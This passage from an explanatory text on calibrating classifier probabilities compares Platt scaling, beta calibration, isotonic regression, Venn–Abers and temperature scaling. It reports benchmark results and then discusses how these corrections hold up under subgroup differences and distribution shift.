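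Beta calibration was also significantly better than Platt scaling for naive Bayes, logistic regression and neural networks. The two methods performed about equally for support vector machines and scikit-learn's AdaBoost, whose predictions cluster near 0.5. Platt scaling took probabilities as input in these experiments, so they don't show whether it would do as badly with log-odds.

### Venn–Abers prediction and splines

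Venn–Abers prediction reduces isotonic regression's tendency to output 0 and 1. For each new case, it fits the isotonic curve twice, first as if the case were negative and then as if it were positive. If the two fits give the case probabilities p₀ and p₁, the corrected probability is

p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

Adding a new case with a vote share of 0.75 to the eight calibration cases above gives p₁ = 1 if the case is labelled positive. Labelling it negative forces a merge with the four cases before it, three of them positive, so p₀ = 3/5. The corrected probability is 1 / 1.4 = 0.71, whereas isotonic regression alone would give 1. The gap between p₀ and p₁ also shows how little information the calibration set provides about such a case.

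Spline calibration fits a smooth curve of joined cubic pieces, with a penalty for bending. A second spline method fits a curve to the cumulative count of positive cases, which is less noisy, and uses the slope of that curve as the probability.

### Matching the correction to the distortion

The methods suit different errors. In this table, s stands for the log-odds of the model's prediction p:

| Correction | Corrected log-odds | Distortion it can repair |
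|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | s / T | Predictions too extreme or too moderate by the same factor everywhere |
| Platt scaling on a score or vote share | af + c | An S-shaped reliability diagram, as with boosted trees |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | as + c | Too extreme or too moderate, and also too high or too low overall |
| Beta calibration | a log p − b log(1 − p) + c | Different errors at the two ends |
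| Isotonic regression | Any rising step function | Any error that leaves the cases in the right order, given enough data |

For a model that outputs probabilities, log-odds are usually the better input to Platt scaling. A linear function of the probability gives nearly the same value for predictions of 0.99 and 0.9999, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2. AdaBoost's vote share doesn't need this conversion because, although it runs from 0 to 1, it is a linear function of the score F, which is already on a log-odds scale.

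None of these methods is meant to correct predictions that rank cases in the wrong order. If patients with a predicted risk of 0.4 fall ill more often than those with a predicted risk of 0.6, isotonic regression can only give both groups the same risk.

### How many calibration cases each method needs

Isotonic regression can correct every distortion that Platt scaling can, but it needs more data. In the 2005 comparison, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana doubled the calibration set repeatedly from 32 to 8,192 cases. They ran ten trials on each of the eight problems and averaged the squared error.

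Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression for all nine learning methods plotted when there were fewer than about 200 to 1,000 calibration cases, depending on the model. With 1,000 or more, isotonic regression was always at least as good. For the best boosted trees, the companion paper puts the point where the two perform equally well higher, at about 2,000 cases.

The effect of each correction also depended on the shape of the distortion. Platt scaling improved boosted trees, boosted stumps and support vector machines even with very small calibration sets, because its two fitted parameters were enough to describe their S-shaped distortion. With large sets, Platt scaling and isotonic regression performed almost equally well on these models. A logistic curve fits the distortion of naive Bayes poorly, so isotonic regression did better on that model as the calibration set grew.

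Neural networks, bagged trees and logistic regression gained little even from the largest calibration sets, and calibrating on small sets made them slightly worse. Fitting a correction always adds some random error, and these models had little miscalibration to remove.

### CalArena

Berta and colleagues compared far more corrections in CalArena, their 2026 benchmark of nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. They judged each correction by its post-hoc improvement, the loss on the test data before correction minus the loss after it. Relabelling predictions can't reduce refinement error, so any fall in a proper loss must come from better calibration. A correction that blurs useful differences between cases raises the loss, which lowers its post-hoc improvement.

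Their main loss was squared error. The table gives the average improvement on binary problems, multiplied by 100, so 0.30 means that squared error fell by 0.003:

| Correction | Classical tabular models | Newer tabular models | Vision networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 0.25 | 3.21 |
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 0.25 | 3.17 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.39 |
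| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.08 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 0.14 | 2.81 |
| Spline calibration | 0.35 | 0.22 | 2.85 |
| Venn–Abers prediction | 0.28 | 0.16 | 3.48 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.02 |
| Bins of equal width | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.36 |
| Bins with equal numbers of cases | −0.44 | −0.30 | 2.60 |

(Quadratic scaling adds the square of the log-odds to Platt scaling. The two binning methods replace each prediction with the share of positive calibration cases in its bin.)

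The gains were about ten times as large for vision networks as for tabular models. On tabular data, even the largest average gains have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The vision result comes from only 13 combinations of model and dataset, but the gains there are large enough that the intervals for most methods exclude zero.

Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on log-odds and beta calibration had the best win rates across the three groups. These methods all apply a logistic function to logarithms of the predicted probabilities. For vision networks, the gain from Platt scaling was three times as large when it was applied to log-odds rather than probabilities, as expected when many predictions lie near 0 and 1.

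Smooth curves did better than steps. Berta and colleagues included a variant of isotonic regression that joins the centres of the steps with straight lines. On tabular data, this small change raised the average gain from 0.23 to 0.30 for classical models and from 0.15 to 0.21 for newer ones.

The choice of loss used to judge a correction matters most for isotonic regression. For classical tabular models, isotonic regression lowered squared error by 0.002 but raised log loss by 0.16, because it sometimes predicted a probability of 0 or 1 and was wrong. Venn–Abers prediction lowered log loss by 0.016 on the same problems, slightly more than beta calibration. Manokhin and Grønhaug ranked corrections by log loss, which may partly explain why Venn–Abers did so well in their benchmark.

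Berta and colleagues also used XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost to correct probabilities, with the original probabilities as input. These more complicated correctors mostly did worse than the dedicated methods, even though they had the advantage of early stopping. A small CatBoost model improved when the researchers limited the depth of its trees and required its output to rise with the original prediction.

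With more than two classes, the number of fitted values can grow quickly. Vector scaling gives each of K classes its own slope and shift. Matrix scaling lets every class's score affect every other class, which takes K(K + 1) numbers, or 10,100 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The average improvements in squared error, again multiplied by 100, were:

| Correction | Fitted numbers | Six vision datasets | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
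|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 4.09 | 0.32 |
| Vector scaling | 2K | 4.83 | 0.00 |
| Matrix scaling | K(K + 1) | −10.12 | – |
| Structured matrix scaling | K(K + 1) | 5.17 | – |
| Isotonic regression for each class | – | 4.16 | −1.46 |

Matrix scaling overfitted badly. Structured matrix scaling, which uses the same formula but adds penalties that depend on the number of classes and calibration cases, ranked first. The formula's flexibility therefore helped only with suitable penalties. On ImageNet, matrix scaling would need about a million parameters, so the researchers left it out. The best method there was a variant of temperature scaling that mixes the scaled prediction with the original one and with equal probabilities for all classes.

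Berta and colleagues used fixed settings for every method, and some methods might do better with tuning. Several of the researchers had also helped develop quadratic scaling and structured matrix scaling.

### Correction doesn't add information

No correction can lower the refinement error, and a correction that maps different predictions to the same value, as step functions and binning do, can raise it. In Lavi and colleagues' XGBoost experiments, simple binning lowered the AUC from 0.821 to 0.790, while Platt scaling left it unchanged.

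Differences in refinement between models therefore remain after correction. Horowitz and Gal trained image networks in eight ways and applied temperature scaling to each. On the CIFAR datasets, the expected calibration errors ranged from 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points before correction and from 0.5 to 1.1 afterwards. The differences in log loss shrank much less. For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the corrected log loss was 0.186 after ordinary training and 0.219 after training with label smoothing.

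The lowest value, 0.170, came from the paper's own method, which trains the network to give similar predictions for images it represents similarly. This training changes what the network learns as well as the size of its scores, so fitting a temperature afterwards can't reproduce the gain. On text, the method's advantage was small and other training methods did better.

### Errors that differ between subgroups

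Correcting errors like those at the two hospitals in the previous section requires information about the case besides its prediction. Lavi and colleagues take this information from the model itself. For tree ensembles, they group cases that reach similar leaves or whose attributes influence the prediction in similar ways. They then fit a separate correction for each group, with a penalty that keeps it close to the overall correction, because a small group may have too few calibration cases for a reliable curve of its own. For a new case, they combine the groups' corrections according to how close the case is to each group.

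Across six tabular datasets and six sizes of XGBoost model, the best grouped correction had a lower log loss than the best single correction in all 36 comparisons, but the median gain was only 0.24%. On average, a single Platt curve had already removed about 20% of the uncorrected log loss. The subgroup errors that the grouped method could find were therefore real but small. Its groups come from the model's internal structure, so they may not match the age groups or hospitals that a user cares about, and the method doesn't guarantee calibration within those.

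An example from the same paper shows why expected calibration error can't be used to judge such a method. Two equally large groups have positive rates of 0.7 and 0.3, and a model that predicts 0.5 for everyone has an expected calibration error of 0. A grouped correction that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 is closer to each group's true rate and lowers the log loss from 0.693 to 0.632, but it raises the calibration error to 0.1.

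### When the data change

A correction describes the model's errors on cases like those in the calibration set. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested what happens when the classes stay the same but contain new subtypes, as if a network had to recognise dogs of breeds absent from its training images. The temperature came from held-out images of familiar subtypes. On one dataset, the results for a 50-layer ResNet were:

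| Images | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subtypes | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| New subtypes | 21.7% | 17.8% |

The correction was nearly perfect on familiar subtypes, but the network remained far too confident on new ones. Temperature scaling reduced the error on new subtypes by 18% to 57% across the four datasets, but it did not close the gap with familiar subtypes for any of the five network designs tested. Vector scaling did best on familiar subtypes and worst on new ones. On one dataset, its error on new subtypes was 25.3%, compared with 19.6% for temperature scaling. A correction that fits the calibration set more closely may depend more on details that don't carry over to new subtypes.

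*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar failure in models that classify satellite images. A temperature fitted on clean images left the calibration error on degraded images essentially unchanged. Under heavy cloud it increased the error, although log loss still improved. A different output layer roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, but it tripled the calibration error on clean images. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) argues that corrections designed for graph networks, which classify the nodes of a network such as a citation graph, have the same weakness as temperature scaling. Their developers had tested them only on data like the training data.

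*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports a more optimistic result, with lower calibration error even under severe changes. Its method adjusts the temperature according to where a prediction ranks among the model's confidence values. The argument requires the order of these values to stay roughly the same. Even then, some overconfidence can remain, because the order alone doesn't show how far accuracy has fallen.

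Correction can work if the user knows what kind of change has occurred. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) distinguishes two kinds, which have different remedies. In a covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the chance of a positive outcome for each kind of case stays the same. Giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new data can then help, provided the calibration set contains every kind of case that will occur. In the experiment above, the calibration set contained no images of the new subtypes, so no weighting could have made it representative.

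In a label shift, the base rate changes but the cases within each class look the same as before. Suppose a model was calibrated when half the patients had a disease, and now only 10% have it. The odds of disease before looking at the patient have fallen from 1 to 1/9, so the odds for each prediction must be divided by 9. A prediction of 0.8, or odds of 4, becomes 0.31. The adjustment is exact only if the disease looks the same in the new patients, which can't be confirmed from predictions without outcomes.
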